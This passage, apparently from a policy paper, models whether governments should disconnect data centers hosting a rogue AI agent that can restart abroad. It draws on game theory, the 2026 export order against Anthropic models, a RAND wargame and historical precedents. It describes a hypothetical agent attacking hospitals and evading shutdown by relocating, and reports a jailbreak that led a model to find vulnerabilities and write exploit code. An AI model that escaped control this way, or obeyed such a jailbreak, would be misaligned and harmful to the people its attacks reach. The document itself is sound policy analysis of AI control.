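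In half the groups, the threshold was known to be 150 chips, or 15 per student. If every student gave 15, each would pay €6, keep €5 of the €11, and receive €7.50 from the group. A student who instead gave nothing would save the €6 but cause the €15 loss for everyone, ending up €9.75 worse off. In the other half, a spinning wheel set the threshold afterward at anything from 100 to 200. Within that range, each additional chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A student who bought one for €1 got back only 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the payment, although the chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole.

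When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, and in each of the other two, one student's broken pledge caused the failure. When the threshold was uncertain, average contributions were about half as large, and catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely in the other four. In some groups the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference.

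Students also used pledges differently depending on whether they knew the threshold. When they knew it, 98 percent gave at least what they had promised. When they didn't, at least three quarters gave less, and they used pledges mainly to encourage others.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. They predicted from theory that this would happen at a range 15.8 chips wide, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 that an expensive chip costs its buyer after the 5-cent payment. They compared five ranges of increasing width, with ten groups in each.

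| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 groups that were not certain to succeed, the chance of escape was still at least 30 percent. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions, which leaves the three rows between them as the new evidence. Even so, the drop between widths of 10 and 20 occurs where the theory predicted.

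For the five hosts, the unknown threshold is the number of places where copies of the agent are running. Let *q* be the chance that five orders together end the threat. If all act, each state now expects 100*q* − 10, while a lone refuge still gets 40, so the last state joins only if *q* is above 0.5. If *q* is between 0.1 and 0.5, acting together is still better than doing nothing, but each state does better by staying out. In that range the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, as it did in the experiments.

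Doubt about where the agent is running also raises the probability a state must assign to all four others acting, from 0.375 to 30 ÷ (100*q* − 20). If *q* is 0.8, that probability must be at least 50 percent, or 84 percent for each state. If *q* is 0.6, it must be at least 75 percent, or 93 percent for each. Good evidence about where the agent is running can therefore do as much for cooperation as reassurance from other governments.

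The experiments are only a rough guide to how governments would behave. A student who held back saved a few euros at most, while a refuge state also takes its neighbors' business, which makes real cooperation harder. But governments can also watch each other and respond, which makes cooperation easier, whereas the students chose only once. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups that face none. In an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues, the players knew the threshold but could not communicate, and only half the groups reached it. Barrett attributes the failures mainly to the lack of communication.

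### When one state should act whatever the others do

So far a lone order has achieved nothing. In three situations, however, it achieves enough to be worth 30, and a state can then decide without predicting what other states will choose.

**The harm falls mainly at home.** Some of the harm may depend on where the machines are. For example, an agent might reach hospital systems through a domestic network that rejects foreign connections, and lose that access when it restarts abroad. Let *D* be the part of the 100 that the state's own order ends even if no other state acts. Acting alone then yields *D* − 30, so in the assurance game a state with *D* above 30 acts whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state could also gain by being the only refuge, so *D* has to be slightly more than 33. If about a third of the harm is local, the government can therefore decide to act without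 considering what its neighbors will do.

Such a state also makes the decision easier for the other four. Once it has acted, each of them has only three governments left to worry about and needs 72 percent confidence in each, down from 78 percent.

**The host is pivotal.** Other countries don't have room for all of a large host's work, so its order reduces the total amount of work done. At 80 percent utilization, if a host with a share *s* of world capacity disconnects everything, the others can run at most (1 − *s*) ÷ 0.8 of the original work. If harm is proportional to the work done, the order is worth more than 30 to the host when *s* is above 44 percent. If the United States has 54 percent of capacity, about 57 percent of the work could continue elsewhere. Its order would remove harm worth 42.5, for a net gain of 12.5. When chips are so scarce that utilization reaches 95 percent, a host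 with a third of capacity is nearly large enough for its order to be worth 30.

These figures keep the cost at 30, although a country with half the world's AI computing might lose much more by disconnecting it. They also apply only until other countries build more capacity, and only to harm that grows with the amount of computing.

**A short interruption gives defenders useful time.** Suppose the harm of 100 would build up evenly over 20 weeks, and one country's order stops the system for a week before it restarts abroad. The pause itself prevents only 5 of that harm, but during that week software companies may close the security holes that the agent uses, and its victims may change their passwords. If these steps reduce all later harm by a share *r*, the order is worth 5 + 95*r*, which exceeds its cost of 30 when *r* is above 26 percent. If a brief order costs the state only 10, *r* needs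 to be above about 5 percent. *r* includes only the protection that defenders could not have achieved with the system still running.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists steps that authorities would want to take in such an emergency, including finding the hardware on which a rogue system is running, stopping it from spreading, and urging people not to cooperate with it. Finding the hardware could be "very difficult or effectively impossible", according to the paper, so a building where investigators have already located the agent is valuable. Its machines may hold the agent's working files, passwords it has stolen and the addresses of other copies. Investigators can use these even if the agent keeps running elsewhere, provided they isolate the machines from the network before anyone cuts the power, which would erase anything held only in memory.

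A country that acts alone may gain about six months, as with China's mining ban, or no time, as with the agent in the opening case, which is already running in two other countries. For that agent, the reasons to issue the order alone are to secure the evidence in the building and to stop whatever harm depends on local access.

The time that one state gains by acting also benefits the others, since a patch its engineers write protects every country. This is Hirshleifer's third way of combining contributions, the best-shot rule, under which everyone gets as much as the largest single contribution provides. Hirshleifer found that people hold back most under this rule, because each can wait for someone else to do the work. A government that would gain from acting alone should therefore expect little help paying for it, and may wait too long hoping a neighbor will go first.

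### The premises of the argument against acting alone

The first premise, that the acting state bears the cost of its order, holds in all these cases. But whether acting alone is worthwhile depends on whether the order saves the state more than it costs.

The second premise, that the work resumes elsewhere, is false for a pivotal host, at least until others have built more capacity. For a state that wants to buy time, the premise is true only after a delay. Where the harm is local, the work may resume in full, but the premise no longer supports the conclusion, because the relocated agent has lost its access to the hospitals.

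That last case shows that the argument relies on an unstated premise, that an order is worth something only if it ends the threat everywhere and for good. The conclusion follows once this premise is added, but without it a state can bear the losses, see all the work resume abroad, have no other state follow, and still be better off than if it had not acted.

The third premise, that other hosts do not follow, is sound in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game it can be self-fulfilling, because each government abstains if it expects the others to abstain. If the same five governments, with the same payoffs, had expected each other to join, they would all have joined. So a government can't cite its neighbors' inaction as proof that they would not have joined it, since they may have abstained because they expected it to abstain.

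### Do governments weigh payoffs in a crisis?

One objection is that no government decides by comparing payoffs. Ministers facing a rogue agent would have only hours to decide, with poor information and frightened colleagues. They would not estimate how much displaced business a neighbor would gain. They might act from a sense of duty, or freeze, whatever the payoffs.

Hirshleifer notes that disasters tend to bring out an extraordinary amount of unselfish behavior, but he explains it through incentives. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, the situation is close to a weakest-link problem, and shirking is no longer attractive. He is also writing about people within one community, who may trust each other more than governments do.

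Ministers don't have to do any calculations for the model to apply, because its results depend on a few rough judgments, such as whether one refuge could sustain most of the harm and whether investigators have found most of the copies. Officials can make the first judgment in advance, when they write emergency plans, and ministers would ask their investigators about the second anyway. These judgments can influence the decision even if they are wrong. As Roussel and colleagues point out, states act on the costs they perceive, so a government that overestimates what its neighbors would gain may abstain when it should have acted.

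The objection also weakens the case of the people most likely to raise it. If governments ignored costs in a crisis, they would ignore the loss of business and investment too, and the fear of being the only country to bear that loss could not stop them from acting.

A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. The model assigns payoffs to states, but politicians make the decisions and have payoffs of their own. A minister who cuts off a data center will get the blame for every hospital system that goes down, while few voters will notice the attacks that were prevented. For that minister the 30 may feel more like 80, so the government may not act even where the country would gain by acting alone.

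## Whether fear of losing alone has held governments back

The five-state model shows how fear of losing alone could stop a government from acting. Whether it has ever done so depends on what counts as evidence.

### What would count as evidence

A clear example would be a government that believed an AI system was dangerous, had the power to disconnect it, and left it running only because it expected other governments not to follow.

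Most inaction has simpler explanations than fear of going first. A government may lack the legal authority to act, as Colgan and colleagues found for cutting electricity to AI facilities in the United States. AI companies may have successfully lobbied it not to act, or its officials may doubt the danger. In all these cases, the government would probably not have acted even if every other host state had, so fear of going first made no difference.

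Public statements do little to show which of these explanations is right. A politician who doubts the danger, or who depends on the industry's donations, can say that China would get ahead because that sounds better than the real reason. Records of private deliberations would be better evidence, as would a government changing its mind as soon as others acted, without learning anything new about the danger.

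No government is publicly known to have decided against disconnecting AI facilities because it feared losing alone. This is only weak evidence that the fear doesn't matter, because a government that decides against such an order has little reason to announce it. Several governments have acted alone to restrict computing. China banned Bitcoin mining, Italy blocked ChatGPT, and New York paused large data centers despite warnings that developers would build elsewhere.

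### The objection that China would move faster

American legislators make the argument most openly when discussing new data centers. After Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building them, Senator Mark Warner called the idea "idiocy" at an Axios event and said it "simply means China is going to move quicker," according to VTDigger. Other critics in both parties said a moratorium would disarm the United States in its competition with China.

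Warner was giving a reason not to go first, but his remark meets only part of the test. He did not say he would support a moratorium if China adopted one too. He was also talking about future construction, and a legislator can oppose restrictions on that while still favoring an order against a system that is attacking hospitals. He represents Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, so he had a local reason to object whatever China did.

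Sanders instead attributes Congress's inaction to industry political spending of $150 million or more. That explanation is no better established than Warner's, since a large donation doesn't show that any legislator would otherwise have voted differently. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because a legislator who wants to please a donor needs an argument that voters will accept.

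### Hassabis and Amodei on slowing down

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies came closer to saying that they would slow down if others did.

Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger AI models, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other large AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, reports the exchange, citing Robert Wright's *Nonzero* newsletter. Because the question assumed that the other companies would pause, his answer shows that he would favor a joint pause but doesn't show that he would refuse to pause alone.

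At a panel with Hassabis on January 20, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that companies could not simply slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be very hard to reach. The World Economic Forum has published a transcript, and press reports such as *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* repeated the remark. At the same session, Amodei expected AI to reach the level of Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). He therefore believed the matter was urgent but still gave the behavior of others as his reason for continuing.

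These preferences resemble those in an assurance game, but they are the preferences of company heads, not governments. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and investors to a competitor, while a government can order all the companies in its jurisdiction to pause at once. A company also gives up nothing by promising to slow down if everyone else does, as long as that seems unlikely to happen. Amodei's remark is better evidence of what he would ask governments to arrange than of what has restrained them.

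### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Five months later, the US government took two of Anthropic's models out of service while comparable models from other companies stayed available.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

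*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a disagreement over how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

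At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, the company needed a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use two of its models, and this included its own foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

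On June 26, the department let some organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that there were now adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners," in a letter quoted by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. These partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The models had been offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

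### A doubtful legal basis

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The action was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

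Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter's restrictions covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

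It is harder to say whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, since the user receives answers but never the weights. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It could argue that such use is an export because a competitor can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a method called distillation. But the same rules don't treat ready-to-run software as an export when a foreigner receives it inside the United States, even though a skilled person can reconstruct some of the original code from it.

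Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the department's undersecretary for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The government had therefore acted within hours on an untested power. Doubts about legal authority may delay an order less when it targets a single company that is likely to obey.

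### What the order cost

Estimates of the cost are mostly qualitative. The models were three days old when they went offline, and most businesses had not yet built them into their products. Forrester's *Total Recall* therefore described a substantial effect on businesses as unlikely, and IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted little immediate economic damage in Europe. Some customers disagreed. In an NDTV report, Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian company Indusface, called the shutdown "an operational shock" for Indian businesses.

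Customers could switch to Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.8, to GPT-5.5, or to a cheaper but weaker Chinese model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Fortune (2026). Its V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens (pieces of words), compared with $50 for Fable 5. The closest substitutes were American, so much of the displaced business could stay in the United States. A small host state lacks this advantage, because its customers' closest alternative may be the same model hosted across the border.

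The United States may lose more later if European customers leave. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that the European Commission saw the order as another reason for Europe to become technologically independent. European researchers disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks the large data centers and electricity it would need. Any loss of European customers would therefore be slow.

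Anthropic and its users also face continuing drawbacks. To get the models back, the company trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing capacity.

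### How far the order counts against the fear

The June order shows that fear of losing ground to China does not always stop a government from restricting its own AI industry while competitors carry on. An AFP report carried by Japan Today called it unprecedented for a government to ban a domestic company's advanced model outright. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had expected the United States and China to tie in the AI race, said the administration had now set back the American effort.

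But competition with China was also a reason for the order. An export control keeps a technology away from foreign rivals, so officials who worried about China could support it. The administration was on bad terms with Anthropic too. The Pentagon had already stopped working with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Officials may have found it easier to impose such losses on Anthropic than on a company they liked. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But it did ask OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to DW.

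The government also seems to have believed that Fable 5 posed a danger that other models did not. If so, it wouldn't have expected the harm to continue elsewhere, so it wasn't accepting the kind of loss that a host state accepts when it disconnects one of several copies. If Anthropic was right, an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and the harm could continue almost unchanged. Even then, the order achieved something by itself, since it made the company fix the weakness.

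Fear of losing ground may have shortened the order. While the controls were in force, Sacks wrote that the administration wanted the problem fixed and the model back "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick end because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress brought up the consequences for American competitiveness. A government may be willing to go first for three weeks but not for a year, so this case offers little reassurance to a host state that needs a long disconnection.

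### A home state's order and a host state's order

The United States acted as Anthropic's home state. It sent the company a letter and took no physical action against any facility, which affects both what stops and what can move abroad.

| | Home state's order to a company | Host state's order to a facility |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | The named models, at every site the company controls | All the work in one building, or on the machines that the order names |
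| What continues | The company's other models, and its competitors' models | The same model at sites in other countries |
| Where users go | To a different model | Often to the same model in another cloud region |
| What happens to the chips | They can run other models | They stand idle |
| Who may gain | Competing developers | Competing host states |

Anthropic could run other models on its chips during the ban, and it switched Fable 5 back on within a day of getting permission. The June case therefore doesn't show how much a host state would lose by leaving a whole AI facility idle.

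### RAND's exercises with a rogue AI

No government has publicly faced a decision like the one in the opening case, so simulations are the closest substitute. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency at RAND, an American research organization. Participants played senior officials on the US National Security Council who had to advise the president. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns.

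In the first turn, a cyberattack hits robots, drones, self-driving cars, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

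| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not prepare for a confrontation with China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the right response in the second.

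A host state that disconnects a facility alone would face the same difficulty. Its neighbors might be ready to follow if they believe the source is a rogue agent, but not if they believe it is a foreign intelligence operation. The first state therefore needs to persuade them both that the danger is real and that it has correctly identified the source.

Participants also looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. They would also need help from the companies, including foreign ones, that make and run the machines. And they asked for better estimates of the economic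 and social damage that their emergency measures would cause.

By the second turn, participants in every run considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis, but also ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was dealing with the attack. This is a military risk of going first, since a state that has shut down part of its own infrastructure may be easier to attack.

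Smith and colleagues list seven issues on which the participants' decisions depended, and the loss of AI business to other countries is not among them. That suggests fear of this loss weakens once people have died, but the exercises were a poor test of it. The participants had no real investments or voters to lose, and the threat in the scenario was everywhere at once. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, 11 of them in the fourth run. The organizers also adjusted the scenario between runs, so the four runs weren't exact repetitions. A fairer test would involve a single facility, limited harm and a neighboring country ready to take the business.

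### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, one government went first and the others followed within three days. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff and killed all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier. On March 11, China's aviation regulator ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the model, which idled 96 aircraft, about a quarter of those in service worldwide. Indonesia did the same that day.

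On March 12, Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union, among others, suspended flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, still saw no basis for grounding it and said that no foreign regulator had given it data that would justify doing so. On March 13, Canada's transport minister grounded the plane, citing satellite tracking data that suggested similarities between the two flights. The United States followed hours later, and the FAA cited the satellite data and new evidence from the crash site.

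China's order does not fully explain the groundings that followed, because the other regulators had seen the same two crashes and many might have acted anyway. Going first was also comparatively safe, because a regulator that grounds an aircraft protects its own passengers whatever other countries do. In the model's terms, most of the harm was local. Airlines could also use other planes, and Chinese airlines later sought compensation from Boeing.

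But earlier groundings made it harder for the remaining regulators to keep the plane flying. On March 11, a regulator that grounded it risked criticism for overreacting. Two days later, most of the world had grounded it, and a regulator that still allowed it to fly risked having to explain another crash to the public. The minister in the previous section feared blame for every hospital system that went down. Once a few neighboring countries had disconnected their copies of an agent, the minister might fear more blame for leaving it running.

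The regulator in Boeing's home country was the last major one to act. Its officials knew the aircraft best, but they had also approved it, and Boeing was one of the country's largest exporters. A government that has licensed or promoted a domestic AI developer could be slow for the same reasons. China had less to lose from damaging Boeing, especially during a trade dispute with the United States. Other governments may therefore more readily follow a first mover that has no commercial interest in the outcome.

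### The travel bans after South Africa reported Omicron

South Africa had the opposite experience in November 2021. On November 25, its scientists announced that they had found a heavily mutated variant of the coronavirus, which the World Health Organization (WHO) named Omicron the next day. Britain said that same evening that it would halt flights from South Africa and five neighboring countries. The European Union and the United States announced their own restrictions on November 26, and dozens of countries did the same within days, although the WHO advised against it.

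South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill at detecting variants. Tourists canceled trips just before the peak season. Tulio de Oliveira, a scientist who helped identify the variant, warned that the loss of flights was delaying laboratory supplies needed to study it. The bans did not keep Omicron out. Dutch health authorities soon found it in samples taken before the South African announcement, and Britain and the United States lifted their restrictions on travel from southern Africa in December, when the variant was already spreading within both countries.

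South Africa reported a danger without shutting anything down, so its case isn't a direct parallel to that of a state that orders a disconnection. But such an order also reveals that a dangerous system has been running on the state's territory. Other governments could respond by blocking network traffic from that country or steering their companies away from its data centers, even if copies of the same agent were running in their own countries.

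### When other governments follow

Other regulators quickly joined China in grounding the aircraft, and other governments quickly joined Britain in banning flights. Both measures were easy to copy and seemed to protect a country's own people without anyone else's help. South Africa had raised the alarm, and it suffered because the easiest measure to copy was directed against it.

The first country to disconnect in the opening case therefore has to consider what its neighbors can most easily do in response. If they know only that an agent was running in the first country, cutting off that country's networks will look like the obvious precaution. That would do them little harm, but it would leave the copies on their own territory running. If they also know which of their own buildings contain copies, leaving those buildings connected becomes harder to defend to their voters. Investigators have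 found the buildings in all three countries, so the first government can tell the other two where theirs are before it announces its order.

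## Measures that stop other countries from taking the displaced work

A government that knows where copies of the agent are running on its territory may still leave them connected, because it can profit from work that other countries have stopped. In the five-state model with proportional harm, the last state stays out because it gets 90 by joining and 115 by abstaining, including 40 from the displaced business it gains as the only refuge. If the other states could reduce that 40 to zero, the last state would get only 75 by abstaining, so it would join.

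### How much of the gain has to go

A measure against refuge states can work even if it removes only part of their gain. Joining becomes the better choice for a refuge state once its gain falls below 15, so the other states need to remove a little over 60 percent of it.

Without the gain from taking displaced work, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. A state still abstains if it expects even one of the other four to abstain. But if the others decide independently, it acts once each of them is about 71 percent likely to act, whereas with the gain it would abstain even if it were certain that they would all act.

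The improvement is smaller where a single refuge keeps all the harm alive, because that was an assurance game from the start. Abstaining now yields 0 whether or not the other four act, so if *p* is the chance that they all do, acting is better when

90*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 0

which means *p* > 0.25, down from 0.375. The confidence a state needs in each of the others falls from about 78 percent to 71.

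Penalizing states that haven't acted can achieve more than removing their gain from displaced work. When harm is proportional and there is no displaced business to win, a state that sees one, two or three others act still does better by abstaining, but only by 5. If the states that have acted can impose a penalty of more than 5 on every state that hasn't, each further state gains by following, and one state's order can lead the rest to act. A single small country probably couldn't impose that penalty. If all the harm continues as long as one refuge remains, the penalty would have to exceed 30, because each state loses that much by issuing an order and the orders achieve nothing until the last state joins.

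Governments could use four kinds of measure for this purpose:

| Measure | What it requires | Whom it binds | How fast it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports conditional on the buyer's laws | Control over the supply of chips | Chipmakers, exporters and resellers | Months to years | Chips already abroad keep running |
| Order covering all of an operator's sites | The home state's consent | One company, in every country | Hours to days | Another company runs the system |
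| Rule tied to the users' market | A market that companies don't want to lose | Companies that serve users there | Days to months | The system keeps running for everyone else |
| Threat against the refuge state's facilities | The ability to find and damage them | The refuge state's government | At once, if the government believes it | Attack on the wrong target, or war |

### The Montreal Protocol's bans on trade with outsiders

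In the 1980s, governments faced a similar problem with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories. CFCs damage the ozone layer equally wherever they escape, so closing a factory in one country did not protect the ozone layer if another country opened one. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, originally required countries to halve their use and production of the main CFCs by 1998. Later amendments required a full phase-out, which developed countries had to complete by the end of 1995.

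The treaty would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. This is a minimum-participation clause, which delays obligations until enough states, or the right ones, have joined. It meant that no state would have to cut CFCs under the treaty while most of the market stayed outside. It also ensured that the trade bans covered a large market from the first day.

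Under UNEP's *Article 4*, the part of the Montreal Protocol on trade with non-members, members had one year to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from those countries. They then had to list products that contain the chemicals and ban imports of those too. Members also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and stop subsidizing those exports. A non-member could be exempted from the import bans if it showed that it kept to the treaty's limits.

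South Korea is the best evidence that the trade bans drew states into the Montreal Protocol. Its CFC producers increased their share of domestic consumption from 36 percent in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and the country could probably have become self-sufficient, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty provided for a possible ban on goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, the treaty's technical experts advised against that ban because testing for traces of CFCs would be very expensive and would detect none in some goods. The members accepted the advice, so the possibility of a ban may have helped to bring in an important producer even though the ban was never imposed.

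The bans alone were not enough to bring in other countries. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, when members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. India and China, with nearly 40 percent of the world's population, had made clear that they would not join without adequate money. Membership then rose quickly, and by September 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, remained outside. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the bans from that of the fund. It suggests that the fund brought in India and China, and that the bans then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else, because each new member shrank the market open to outsiders.

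Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that opened up to trade ratified the treaty's later amendments faster. That fits the idea that countries join to protect their trade, but governments that favor open trade may also be quicker to sign treaties in general.

According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about whether the bans were mainly meant to bring in members or to stop factories from moving to non-members. Very few factories are known to have moved for this reason. The bans may only partly explain this, since moving a factory is profitable only while some countries remain non-members.

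### Where the comparison with AI fails

CFCs were an easier case than AI computing in several ways. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Some influential states also had reason to act alone, and the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFC spray cans before the treaty. Governments facing a rogue agent may have none of these advantages. They would also have much less time, because an agent can restart abroad in minutes, whereas South Korea took five years to join the treaty.

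Scientists also expected the ozone layer to recover despite some cheating on the Montreal Protocol. In the mid-1990s, smugglers traded an estimated 20,000 tonnes of banned chemicals a year, often by passing off new CFCs as recycled ones. The protocol is therefore a precedent for limiting AI harms that grow with the amount of computing. But if an AI agent can keep running on one server, a treaty that allowed the same proportion of cheating would fail.

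Border checks are also less useful against AI services than against CFCs. A customs officer can check a refrigerator for CFCs, but an AI model's answer carries no trace of the data center that produced it. In that respect, AI services resemble the electronics that South Korea made with CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol's members decided they could not police. AI chips are more like the CFCs themselves, because a few companies make them and they cross borders as goods.

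### Chip exports that depend on the buyer's laws

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez, would bar anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center in the United States until Congress had passed certain safeguards. It would also require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover chips, networking equipment and storage, and would also apply to American hardware shipped from one foreign country to another or transferred within a country. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says the aim is to stop a global race.

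To count as comparable, another country's laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, guard against job losses, and give the public a share of the industry's wealth. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would need local consent and have to create union jobs. Probably no country has all of these laws, so the export ban would cover almost the whole world from the first day. The United States wouldn't have them at that point either, since the moratorium is meant to last until Congress passes them.

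The bill's conditional ban may suit its purpose, because it would stop American developers from building abroad with American chips. But it would give other governments little reason to disconnect a rogue agent. A government that had shut down its own facilities would face the same ban as one that had welcomed the displaced work, unless it also had the required laws on wages and electricity bills. To support disconnection orders, a conditional ban would need a narrower test, such as whether the buyer's country refuses to host a system that another country has disconnected. Governments could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for countries that comply without joining.

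Even with a better test, an export ban would do little in the first weeks, because the displaced work moves first to chips already abroad. In the five-state model, the other four countries can take on all of one country's work from the start, so the ban would make no difference until their chips became outdated or demand for computing grew.

The ban would help a pivotal host much more. If a country with half the world's capacity disconnects it at 80 percent utilization, three quarters of the work must wait for new capacity abroad. If other countries need American chips to build that capacity, the ban can keep this work from resuming for as long as the ban holds. The United States is the largest host and the home of the leading chip designers, so it could use this measure to protect its own disconnection orders. A small host would need American help to do the same.

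A refuge state could get around the ban by smuggling chips, buying Chinese ones or stockpiling American ones in advance. The bill also restricts only hardware, so a company in a banned country could still rent computing in a country that passed the test. The longer the ban lasted, the more sales American chipmakers would lose, and the harder they would press for exceptions. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) similarly warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work in climate policy may lack credibility and legitimacy.

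### Orders that cover all of an operator's sites

A faster way to stop the agent from moving is to order the operator not to run it anywhere. In the opening case, the agent belongs to a customer that leases machines from the operator. The operator could therefore close that customer's account in every country, delete or isolate the agent's files and refuse to host them again, while continuing to serve lawful customers.

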